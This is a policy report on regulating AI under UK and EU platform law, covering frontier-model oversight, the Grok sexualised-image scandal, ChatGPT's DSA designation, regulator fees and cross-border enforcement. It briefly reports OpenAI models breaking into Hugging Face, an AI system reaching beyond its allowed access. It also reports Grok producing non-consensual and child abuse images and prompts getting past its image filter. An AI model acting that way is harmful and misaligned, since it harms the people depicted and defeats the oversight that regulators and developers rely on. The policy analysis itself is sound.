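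In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal-style package of rules for frontier developers. The package would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

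To block a training run, a government would presumably need evidence that it was dangerous, much as Ofcom needs evidence of a breach. But the wait would apply automatically, without such evidence, and evaluators could use the time to look for it.

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping the rules that are supposed to control them. The charge is more convincing about the tests than about the wait after each much stronger model. If the leading developers help decide what counts as risky training, they could choose standards that their own methods already meet. A large developer can also afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. But the wait would hurt the leading companies most, because it would give their rivals time to catch up.

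A more serious difficulty is that nobody can reliably tell before training what a model will be able to do. A government that had to prove a model would be dangerous would hardly ever succeed. Requiring the developer to prove that it would be safe would let the government block almost anything, since METR found that even a long risk report on existing models could not confidently rule out misalignment. A hostile official could use that uncertainty to punish a company for its politics. Developers in other countries could also continue training while those under the law had to stop.

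The wait could also be criticized as too short. Anthropic published its risk report in August 2026, and METR finished its "relatively lightweight" review of one part in October. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for a review like that, but probably not for a serious dispute about the results. The Commission took 13 months just to go from preliminary findings to a decision on AliExpress.

These objections are weaker if the power to block depends on things a regulator can observe. A government could stop a run when the developer has skipped a required test, refused to let evaluators in, lost control of an earlier model or failed to protect its weights from theft. It wouldn't have to predict what the new model could do, and the developer would know how to get the order lifted. This rule wouldn't cover a dangerous model from a company that had followed every step, so the government would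 still need a way to act on alarming test results. To limit abuse, an order based on test results could expire after 30 days unless an independent court with access to the evaluators' evidence extended it.

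## Platform law applied to AI services: Grok and ChatGPT

Lawmakers wrote the OSA and the DSA with social networks and search engines in mind, but both laws also apply to AI products that share content or search the web. In 2026, regulators in Britain and the EU investigated the social network X under these laws over images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and the Commission put ChatGPT in the DSA's top tier.

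### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and a short prompt, and it would produce an image of that person undressed. Some users did this with photos of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. According to PoliticsHome, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces such material, found "criminal imagery" of girls aged 11 to 13 that Grok appeared to have made.

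Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into, among other things, whether X had updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service and whether it had taken illegal images down quickly (Ofcom, 2026). The Commission opened a separate case under the DSA on 26 January.

By then X had already restricted Grok. It first limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers, according to Sky News' *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation 'ongoing'* (2026). By 15 January it said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of real people, and LBC reports that this restriction covered subscribers too. That was ten days after Ofcom's first contact, but X was also facing public anger and talk of a ban, so the change can't be credited to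 Ofcom alone. The fix was incomplete. The News International cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images, even when users said that the people shown had not consented.

The formal cases have moved much more slowly. In October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had found that accounts without an age check could reach some pornography on X under certain conditions. The fault had little to do with Grok, and X fixed it immediately. By early December neither Ofcom nor the Commission had announced even a provisional decision on the Grok images.

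The EU case may depend on what X omitted from its risk assessments. X has published three annual assessments under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. The first omission is excusable because xAI launched Grok only in November 2023, after the first assessments were due, but the later ones are harder to defend. Vergnolle examined how the companies and their products are connected and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. One of X's reports called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed it as a "low risk item". The Commission fined Temu for assessing a risk badly. Omitting a whole product seems worse, and it should be easier to prove, since the Commission only has to show that the product belonged in the report.

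Before its investigation, Ofcom knew no more than X's readers about what Grok was doing to people's photos. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in October, "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know." Ofcom could have sent X an information notice at any time in 2025, but it had no particular reason to ask about Grok. Vergnolle cites reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of that year. If Ofcom had routinely asked every large service about the staff responsible for each AI feature, it would have learned this before the scandal.

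### What the OSA covers and what it leaves out

Ofcom could investigate X but not, for the same kind of image, the separate Grok app. The OSA's duties on illegal content apply to what users share with each other and to search results. They don't apply to what a chatbot makes for one person. Ofcom (2026) explained the boundary in February:

| What happens | What the OSA requires |
|---|---|
| A user makes an image with Grok and shares it on X | X must assess and reduce the risk of illegal images, and remove them quickly |
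| A chatbot searches the web and shows a user what it found | The company has a search service's duties on illegal and harmful content |
| A chatbot makes a pornographic image for one user | The company must check that the user is an adult |
| A chatbot writes or draws something else illegal for one user, without searching the web | Nothing |

In the third case, a man who has passed the age check could ask a private chatbot for a sexual image of a colleague, and the OSA would not require the company to refuse, even though he would be committing a crime. Since 6 February 2026, it has been illegal in the UK to create such an image or ask for one. But prosecuting users one at a time does little to change a product that makes the images for anyone who asks. Before the Grok scandal, Ofcom had fined a site that uses AI to "nudify" people in photos. It fined the site for weak age checks because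 that was the duty it could enforce.

The gap also affects text. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, the Act's illegal content duties don't apply when it answers from its own model, but the company that runs it may have duties when it looks up the answer online. Users can't be expected to know which it did. Many of them are young. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children use chatbots more than adults do.

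### The new British power

Parliament responded with the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which added section 216A to the OSA. This section lets the Secretary of State amend "any provision" of the OSA to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from people using AI services to commit or assist priority offences, which include terrorism and fraud. Ministers can give AI companies the same duties as platforms to assess and reduce risk, and give Ofcom the same powers over them to demand information and impose fines. They can also make AI companies' duties cover every kind of illegal content, whereas platforms' strictest duties cover only the priority kinds.

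*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explains that the government left the details to regulations so that it could consult fully on new risks and then "move quickly". This weakens scrutiny, because Parliament can only accept or reject regulations, not amend them. Tech Policy Press drew attention to how much of the Act ministers could change this way.

The government has so far been slow to use the power. On 8 December 2026 it opened a consultation on how to use it, which closes on 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow later in 2027. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) lists image, video and audio generators among the services the regulations might cover, as well as tools that act on a user's behalf. If the regulations keep the OSA's rule that a safety duty starts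 only when its first code of practice is in force, AI companies could have until 2028 or later to comply. Ministers should use their power to drop that rule for chatbots, at least for child abuse images, because companies don't need a code to know that they must prevent them.

The law firm Wiggin says the 2026 Act also makes it a crime to make or supply nudification tools. That deals with apps built for the purpose, but criminal law is harder to apply to a general chatbot that will also undress people in images if asked, so the duties on companies still matter.

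### The EU's ban on nudification

The EU amended the AI Act instead. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5, the Act's list of banned practices, has covered AI systems that make sexual or intimate content without consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it bans selling a system for that purpose or selling one without reasonable safety measures to prevent such use. Using a system to make the material is also banned. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as possible safeguards.

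The EU's ban on AI nudification apps covers what the OSA misses because it applies when a company offers the system, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for anyone to share an image. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). A developer that sells a model without assessing whether it could help someone build a weapon faces a fine of at most 3%. The difference is hard to justify by the size of the possible harm, although breaches of the nudification ban are easier to identify.

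Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had not enforced the old one. The complaint is fair for X, which the DSA already required to deal with illegal images on its platform. It is less convincing for standalone apps, where nothing is posted and the DSA's systemic risk duties may never apply. Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped negotiate the change, told Euronews that people saw a "lacuna in the law", and they were right about these apps.

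Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, support the ban on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, but warn that it must not catch legitimate uses. For example, a film studio might use AI in a sex scene with the actors' consent, which the software can't easily verify. The Commission is still consulting on guidelines for the ban, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) gives 8 January 2027 as the closing date. Companies therefore have to provide reasonable safeguards before the Commission has said what it thinks is reasonable.

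A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but the sites may stay up for much longer if their owners are as hard to find as those of the small sites Ofcom has fined. The Commission has also turned to companies it can reach. On the day the ban started, it asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, Benton reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026).

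A similar ban would work less well for most frontier risks. A sexual image of a child is easy to recognise, and no user has a good reason to ask a chatbot for one. But a correct answer about how viruses spread could help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. The regulator would have to judge the model's overall ability and the developer's safeguards rather than rely on a list of forbidden outputs.

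### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to Euronews, OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to March, more than three times the DSA's threshold. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that ChatGPT was the first generative AI service in the DSA's top tier. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to Slaughter and May.

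The legal argument starts from the DSA's definition of a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results "in any format". A written answer with a few links is a format, so ChatGPT can qualify without showing a page of results as Google does. TechCentral.ie's *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission described ChatGPT as a hybrid, which can answer a question with or without searching the internet.

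It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI counted only people who used search, and Ofcom's register in the UK names only "ChatGPT's search function". But Search Engine Journal reads the EU decision as designating ChatGPT itself. The difference matters within a single conversation. Suppose a user asks which painkillers are safe with alcohol, and ChatGPT searches the web. She then asks how many she can take, and it answers from its training. If the DSA covers only search, OpenAI must assess the risk of the first answer but not the second, which could be more dangerous.

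The broader reading is more sensible. The software often determines automatically whether to search, and under the narrower reading OpenAI could reduce its duties by having it search less. The Zalando ruling gives the broader reading only limited support. It let the Commission count all the shop's users but still treated only part of the shop as a platform. OpenAI could make the same distinction, so the Commission should say which answers it expects the first risk assessment to cover.

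### Two assessments of one product

OpenAI will have to assess ChatGPT under the DSA and the model beneath it under the AI Act. The two exercises ask different questions, even when they concern the same software:

| | ChatGPT under the DSA | The model under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What does the service do to the people and societies that use it? | What large-scale harm do the model's abilities make possible? |
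| Typical risk | False answers about an election | Help with a cyberattack |
| Best evidence | Samples of real answers, user surveys, design experiments | Tests by experts who try to bring out the model's full ability |
| When | At least once a year, and before critical new features | Before the model goes on the market, with updates |
| Outside check | Yearly audit | Independent evaluators in many cases, if the developer follows the code |

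Audience size is central to the risk from wrong answers about elections and much less important to the risk of a model helping someone make a pathogen. If each of ChatGPT's 159 million search users asked one question about an election, and 1% of the answers were wrong, ChatGPT would give 1.59 million wrong answers. With 1,000 users it would give ten, too few to be considered a threat to democracy. But a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen would be dangerous with a single user, and limiting the audience would help only if it kept that person out.

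The DSA assessment is also limited to ChatGPT. Other companies build products on OpenAI's models, and a flaw in a model could appear in all of them. Only the AI Act assessment covers the model in those products. A DSA assessment can count towards a developer's AI Act duties, but the AI Act's recitals make an exception for significant risks that the DSA doesn't cover. The AI Office should apply that exception strictly, because a good result on election answers isn't evidence about whether the model can break into a hospital's computers.

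### Extending platform law or writing a separate one

Neither platform law regulates how a developer trains a model. Vergnolle mentions accusations that xAI trained Grok on child abuse images. Even if they were true, the OSA would not require Ofcom to check a model's training data before release. Britain's privacy regulator can examine how a model was trained, because training uses personal data. According to Ofcom, that regulator's investigation of X and xAI covers Grok's development as well as its use. But privacy law would be little help with a model that learned to design pathogens from scientific papers.

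Internal deployment is also outside these laws. The OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face without showing any content to a user. Neither the OSA nor the DSA requires a developer to protect its model weights either. A thief who copied them could run the model with its safeguards removed, and nothing would change on the developer's website. Section 216A wouldn't let British ministers fix this, because it defines an AI service as "an internet service", and a model that a company keeps on its own computers isn't one.

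There is still a good case for extending platform law to chatbots. Ofcom already has broad powers to demand information, and the High Court has upheld its use of them against large companies. Someone who receives an illegal image is harmed whether it came from a stranger or a chatbot, so the protection shouldn't depend on how the product works. A company such as X, which runs a social network with a chatbot inside it, would have one regulator for both. And the new power over priority offences could cover AI agents that send fraudulent messages, which a law limited to posts and search results might not.

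The case for a separate law is strongest for oversight before a model is released. A regulator of frontier models has to see test results that would be dangerous to publish, inspect the security around the weights and sometimes stop a launch. Ofcom would need new experts and secure facilities to do this while also policing thousands of forums and pornographic sites. Stretching the definition of a search engine to cover chatbots also makes the law depend on a product's features. A developer that removed web search from a chatbot might no longer have the duties of a search service, even though the model would be no safer.

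Britain should use section 216A to regulate what chatbots give the public, and pass a separate law, applying from training onwards, for the few developers of frontier models. Ofcom and the regulator enforcing the new law would need a legal right to share what they find, despite the secrecy rules that bind Ofcom. If Ofcom learned that a simple prompt got past Grok's image filter, it should tell the other regulator that week, since the filter on weapons might have the same weakness.

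## The regulators' staff, funding and speed

A separate regulator for frontier models would need funding and would have to compete for staff with the companies it supervises. Britain and the EU both make the industry pay for platform regulation, and companies have challenged the fees in court in both places.

### Staff and budgets

The staff figures below come from the regulators. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, published the estimate of Ofcom's costs in 2023.

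| Team | Staff | Money | Whom it oversees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's online safety group | 450 (October 2026) | An expected £169 million in total up to March 2025 | Perhaps 100,000 providers |
| The Commission's DSA team | About 200 planned for the end of 2025 | About €58 million in fees for 2025 | 28 very large services |
| AI Office | More than 125 (2025) | EU budget | Perhaps a dozen frontier developers, among many others |
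| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | £66 million a year | Leading developers, by agreement |

Ofcom has roughly one person for every 220 providers, while the Commission has about seven people for each very large service. The AI Office would have ten people for each frontier developer if all its staff worked on frontier models, but one unit deals with model safety and most of the others do other work, such as supporting AI research and helping businesses adopt AI.

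The companies have far more staff than the regulators. Meta has said that about 40,000 people work on safety and security for its platforms. When Meta, TikTok and X challenged Ofcom's information notices in October 2026, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the regulator had two people in court against 50 lawyers. Ofcom won, but its lawyers also have to check codes and prepare investigations, so a company that sues can slow other work even if it loses.

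An AI regulator may find technical experts harder to recruit than lawyers. In its annual report for 2025/26, Ofcom describes a competitive market for people with skills in cybersecurity, data and AI. The AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but a fraction of what a leading AI company pays. The institute has still hired well, partly because its staff get to test unreleased models from several companies. An AI regulator could offer the same attraction, but only if it does its own testing. If it mostly reads reports, it will struggle to recruit people with the expertise to check them.

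Cheshire thinks Ofcom is about the right size overall but needs more people for online safety, especially for the under-16 social media ban. He pointed out that Ofcom is much smaller than the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British finance and has around 5,000 staff. Ofcom can't simply hire more people and bill the industry, because it agrees its spending with the government for several years at a time, currently 2025 to 2028.

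### How revenue becomes a fee in the UK

While the OSA was going through Parliament, members agreed that providers, not taxpayers, should fund the regime, according to a minister's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 8th September 2025* (2025). Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) explains how the fees are calculated.

A company first calculates its qualifying worldwide revenue from the regulated parts of its services, which also determines its maximum fine. If the total is below £250 million, or if less than £10 million comes from UK users, the company pays no fee. Ofcom divides its costs by the combined qualifying revenue of all the companies that must pay, and each company pays the resulting percentage of its own qualifying revenue. If Ofcom needed £100 million and the companies had a combined £400 billion, the rate would be 0.025%, and a company with £10 billion would pay £2.5 million.

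Ofcom had indicated a rate of 0.02% to 0.03% for planning purposes, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. At that rate, a company earns the fee in less than three hours.

Deciding which revenue counts is difficult. A video game might let players chat and also sell them costumes for their characters. Under Ofcom's guidance, revenue can count if the company would not have earned it without the regulated part, here the chat. Some players would buy costumes without the chat and others buy them to show their friends, so the company has to divide the revenue on a "just and reasonable basis" and explain how it did so. More than 40 providers submitted figures for the first year, and Ofcom had to send some of them formal demands because they had left out evidence.

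Setting up the fee took two years. Ofcom began consulting in October 2024 and published its decisions in June 2025 (*Statement*, 2025). That November the Secretary of State, Liz Kendall, approved the £250 million threshold. Ofcom still needed a further document on its charging principles before it could send bills, and it issued the first invoices in October 2026. Until then it covered its costs mainly from the licence fees it collects for radio spectrum, and the Act lets it recover that money from the industry later.

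### Meta's case against the formula

Meta was already challenging the formula in the High Court when the invoices went out. It argues that Ofcom should base fees and maximum fines on revenue from the countries where the regulated services operate (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta challenges Ofcom’s online safety fine maths in UK court*). Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, planned to join the case. The court brought the hearing forward from November to 13 and 14 October (High Court, 2026, *Meta Platforms Inc -v- Ofcom*). The judgment was still pending at the start of November (InternetUA, 2026, *Meta, TikTok та X програли суд проти британського регулятора*).

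Meta's lawyer complained that the fee formula makes "a handful of companies" pay most of Ofcom's costs, although the Act covers a wide range of services, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta challenges UK media regulator over fees, fines* (2026). The complaint is true and slightly understates the problem, because Ofcom aimed much of its early enforcement at small foreign sites that pay no fee. But charging those sites would raise hardly any money, since most of them ignore even their fines.

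Meta probably cares more about the maximum fine than about the fee. Ofcom recovers the same total whichever revenue it counts, so changing the formula only moves money between companies. Suppose two companies share a bill of £60 million. Company A earns £90 billion worldwide, including £4 billion in the UK, and company B earns £10 billion worldwide, including £1 billion in the UK. If the fee is based on worldwide revenue, A pays 90% of the bill, or £54 million. If it is based on UK revenue, A pays 80%, or £48 million, and saves £6 million. Counting only UK revenue would also cut A's maximum fine, set at 10% of revenue, from £9 billion to £400 million.

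Meta says a UK-based calculation would still allow substantial penalties, but £400 million is less than two days' revenue for company A. Ofcom replies that the formula sets only the maximum fine, not the amount the regulator will impose. The Next Web's *Meta takes Ofcom to the High Court* reports that Ofcom may have to refund fees if Meta wins. Parliament could have avoided much of this dispute by defining qualifying revenue in the Act instead of leaving the definition to Ofcom.

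### The EU's fee and the cases it lost

The DSA's supervisory fee applies only to very large platforms and search engines. The Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them mainly by each service's average monthly users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit. A company that makes a loss therefore pays nothing, however many users it has, and the profitable companies cover its share. Meta and TikTok objected to this when they challenged their first fees, for 2023.

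In September 2025 the General Court annulled both decisions for a different reason. The Commission had set out its method of counting users in the decisions it sent to each company. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament and member states can block. The court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected the procedure.

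The Commission lost because it had no general rule for counting users, which Zalando had also complained about when it contested its designation. The loss did little damage because the Commission kept the money for the time being and could adopt the same method again in the proper form. Courts can forgive a procedural mistake in setting a fee, but they would probably be less forgiving if a regulator made the same kind of mistake in taking a product off the market.

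### A fee on a dozen AI developers

The AI Act, as passed in 2024, has no supervisory fee for general-purpose models. If lawmakers added one, they couldn't copy the formula from either platform law unchanged. The DSA's cap is based on profit, so it would exempt some of the most important developers, which run at a loss. A fee based on user numbers wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. Revenue is a better measure of ability to pay, but with so few companies, the regulator could end up relying heavily on one of them for funding.

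If twelve developers paid for a £60 million regulator in proportion to revenue, and the largest had 40% of the total revenue, it would pay £24 million. If it then stopped selling in the country, the other eleven would have to pay two thirds more to keep the regulator at the same size. Section 88 of the OSA, in *Part 6 Duties of providers of regulated services*, adds a shortfall to the following year's bill. That works with more than 40 companies, but with only eleven, each would face a sharp increase.

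American banking shows how this kind of dependence can go wrong. The Office of Thrift Supervision got its funding from fees paid by the savings banks it regulated, and 12% to 15% of that money came from Washington Mutual. A bank could move to another regulator by changing its legal status, and the agency would then lose its fees. A US Senate inquiry found that examiners had identified serious problems at Washington Mutual for years without forcing it to fix them. The agency's director called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent" in an email. The bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency.

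A frontier developer can't choose its regulator within a country, but it can threaten to release its models elsewhere first. The best way to protect the regulator from this pressure is to separate what the companies pay from what it receives. The government could collect the fee and guarantee the regulator a fixed budget for, say, five years, whether or not a company pays, sues or leaves. Ministers would still have some influence when they renewed the budget, so the law could also set a minimum amount.

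Lawmakers could spread the fee more evenly by charging part of it per model, which would also match the work involved. If half of the £60 million came from a charge of £1.5 million on each of 20 covered models, and the largest developer had four of them, it would pay £6 million plus 40% of the other £30 million. Its total of £18 million would be 30% of the budget instead of 40%. The charge per model is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so it would be unlikely to keep out a serious competitor.

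### Two timetables

| Stage | OSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Government proposal | White Paper, April 2019 | Commission proposal, April 2021 |
| Becomes law | October 2023 | August 2024 |
| Early duties | Illegal content, March 2025; protecting children, July 2025 | Banned practices, February 2025; general-purpose models, August 2025 |
| Later stages | Full implementation expected by mid-2027 | Enforcement for general-purpose models, August 2026; high-risk systems, December 2027 and August 2028 |

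The OSA will have taken about eight years from White Paper to full implementation. The AI Act started faster, but the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. These duties were due in August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, delayed them by 16 and 12 months respectively. The Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. Job applicants will wait longer for protection, and companies that prepared on time gained little from doing so.

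AI improved a lot during the same period. METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was about five minutes for GPT-4, the best public model when the OSA became law, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month before the duties on illegal content began. In its 2025 study, METR found that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would grow about 80-fold between the OSA's passage and mid-2027. A regulator that took as long to write rules for AI would be writing them for models no longer in use.

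### Why Ofcom took so long

Ofcom told a House of Lords committee that the law limits how quickly it can act. Smith quotes Ofcom as saying it must consult, base decisions on "robust evidence", take account of human rights law and let companies respond. Lewis Silkin notes in *House of Lords committee seeks views on Online Safety Act* (2026) that Ofcom also had to build the regime from nothing while public expectations were high and technology was changing. Cheshire said Ofcom had spent a year and a half writing codes, and that from the outside this looks as if "you are not doing anything".

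Ministers and Parliament have kept adding to Ofcom's work. SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap* lists new duties in the Crime and Policing Act, including duties to take down intimate images within 48 hours and to preserve data automatically when a child dies. The under-16 ban is in addition to these.

Critics answer that Ofcom is too cautious even within these limits. In *Implementation and enforcement of the Online Safety Act* (Kendall, 2025), the minister expressed "deep disappointment" at the delay to the extra duties for categorised services and urged Ofcom to speed up its processes. She also wanted Ofcom to make clear that companies needn't wait for the deadline, but few companies will spend much on a duty that nobody can enforce yet.

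Smith thinks the Act made a slow start inevitable because it required Ofcom to write and consult on dozens of documents. He has long criticised the Act, so he has no obvious reason to make excuses for its regulator. His explanation is convincing for the codes and for the fee, which needed separate decisions on the formula, the threshold and the charging principles. It explains less of Ofcom's caution in individual cases. Cheshire accepts that people see Ofcom as slow and legalistic and wants to change that, but he told MPs that Ofcom would not take stupid risks in important lawsuits.

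### Which delays were worth it

Some of the waiting clearly helped. Ofcom consulted before it sent its information notices, which helped it show the High Court that it had kept an open mind. The long categorisation process kept Wikipedia out of rules that didn't fit it. Consultation also exposed the danger that false entries in an image database could cause harmless pictures to be removed. Giving a company the right to reply before a fine also takes time, but a regulator can get the facts wrong, and without that right AliExpress and X would both have had stronger grounds for appeal.

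Other delays protected nobody. The OSA suspended duties until Ofcom finished the relevant codes, even where the harm was obvious and companies already knew how to reduce it. Ofcom issued the fee documents one after another, although it could have consulted on most of them together. The EU set a date for its high-risk duties without making sure the standards would exist by then.

The EU's rules for frontier models avoided some of this, because developers' duties began on a fixed date whether or not the code of practice was finished. The extra year before enforcement is harder to justify, since several generations of models came out during it. A new law could delay fines for a few months but let the regulator demand information and test models from the first day.

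Preparing before the law passes saves time without weakening anyone's rights. The government confirmed in December 2020 that Ofcom would be the regulator, nearly three years before the OSA became law, and Ofcom used the time to hire people and gather evidence. It published its first draft codes two weeks after the Act passed. Britain has a similar head start on frontier AI, since the AI Security Institute already employs people who test models. If the government moved some of them into a new regulator, the regulator could begin work within weeks, but the government would have to replace them at the institute or lose some of its current testing.

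## Regulating companies based in other countries

A British regulator for frontier AI would have few developers to supervise in the UK. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most leading developers are American, and the best open-weight models come from China. The EU is in a similar position. Platform regulators have had this problem from the start, and the US government has pressed them to leave American companies alone.

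### How each law reaches abroad

The DSA covers services with a "substantial connection" to the EU. According to MediaLaws, a service has one if the company has an establishment there, a significant number of its users live there, or it targets at least one member state. A company with no EU establishment must appoint a legal representative in the EU, who can be held liable for its breaches.

The OSA applies to services with "links with the United Kingdom". A service has such links if it has a large number of UK users or treats the UK as a target market. It also qualifies if there are reasonable grounds to think it poses a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK, so an American suicide forum with a few hundred British readers and no British advertising could fall under the Act. The DSA has no equivalent to this risk test. However, the OSA doesn't require foreign companies to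 appoint a UK representative, so Ofcom can have authority over a company but no one in the UK to contact.

### 4chan's lawsuit

4chan is an anonymous American message board. Ofcom could claim authority over it without the test based on harm, because the site told advertisers it had more than 20 million monthly visitors, over 7% of them British (at least 1.4 million people). In April 2025 Ofcom demanded the site's risk assessment for illegal content, and in August it sent a provisional notice threatening a £20,000 fine plus £100 a day. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) includes the court's account of these events.

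Later that month 4chan and the company behind Kiwi Farms, another forum, sued Ofcom in Washington. They said they had no operations outside the United States and that Ofcom was threatening their constitutional right to free speech. On 15 September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case because American law generally protects foreign governments, including their regulators, from lawsuits. By then Ofcom had imposed £520,000 in penalties on 4chan, according to *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026).

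The judge objected that the companies wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", and he didn't decide whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights. If Ofcom asked an American court to collect its fines, 4chan could defend itself there and would probably win, since American courts have traditionally refused to collect foreign governments' penalties.

Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, told MPs in October that if foreign courts get in the way, Ofcom will at some point "have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money". 4chan's lawyer quoted her in a post titled *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026). The title overstates her concession. She accepted that Ofcom may not recover some of the money, but she did not give up its power to have a site blocked in Britain. According to a report quoted in Tsai's *Ofcom Concedes Defeat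 in 4chan Case* (2026), three of the sites Ofcom had fined have changed nothing, while four now block British users themselves. Those blocks solve Ofcom's problem with the four sites even if they never pay their fines.

4chan is also unusual. By April 2026 Ofcom had sent 197 information notices to businesses with American addresses, and almost all the businesses complied, according to the office of Republican congressman Warren Davidson (2026). Davidson meant this as a complaint, but it is good evidence that a regulator can get information from abroad without a foreign court's help.

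### Washington's response

On 23 December 2025, 18 days after the Commission fined X, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. Fortune (2025) lists them:

- Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had been in charge of the DSA
- Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group behind the estimate of child abuse images made with Grok
- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index
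- Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German digital rights group

Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, accused them of coercing American platforms into suppressing American opinions. *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules* (Bahgat, 2025) reports that Breton called the ban a "witch hunt". France and Germany called it intimidation. In July 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked a State Department visa policy aimed at people who work on content moderation, and the case continues. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that the judge thought a coalition of researchers was likely to show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for their views.

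The House Judiciary Committee, led by the Republican Jim Jordan, subpoenaed ten technology companies for their correspondence with foreign governments. OpenAI received its subpoena in November 2025. Two bills in Congress would stop American courts from enforcing foreign "censorship" laws. The GRANITE Act would also let Americans sue a foreign regulator, but only for a declaration that its order has no force in the United States, according to the R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026). The HOMEFRONT Act, which Davidson introduced on 8 September 2026, would also forbid American agencies to help foreign investigators. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

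The bills would mostly help companies like 4chan. Large platforms have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland, from which the EU could still collect fines (Alexandersson, 2026, *GRANITE ACT*).

Trade threats are more worrying for big economies. In August 2025 President Trump threatened countries that have digital taxes or digital services laws with tariffs and limits on their access to American chips. That December his trade representative threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions, and named the French AI developer Mistral as a possible target.

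The Democrats won the House in November 2026, so Jordan will lose control of his committee and its subpoena power in January. But the White House will still have great influence over trade and foreign policy. *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe's Digital Regulations?* (Jahangir and Jackson, 2026) quotes a campaigner who fears that a president with less power at home will be tougher on Europe.

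### Is it censorship?

The American case is strongest on global rules. Most platforms have one set of content rules for the whole world, because separate national rules are expensive, require the company to track users' locations and are easy to avoid with a VPN. A demand from the European Commission can therefore change what someone in Ohio may post. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) cites an internal TikTok document that describes changes to the company's worldwide guidelines as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act". The new rules restricted some speech that is legal in America, and Americans can't vote the Commission out.

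The committee's other good example is a letter that Breton sent Elon Musk in August 2024, before Musk interviewed Trump live on X. Breton warned that the Commission would make full use of its "toolbox" if harmful content spread to the EU.

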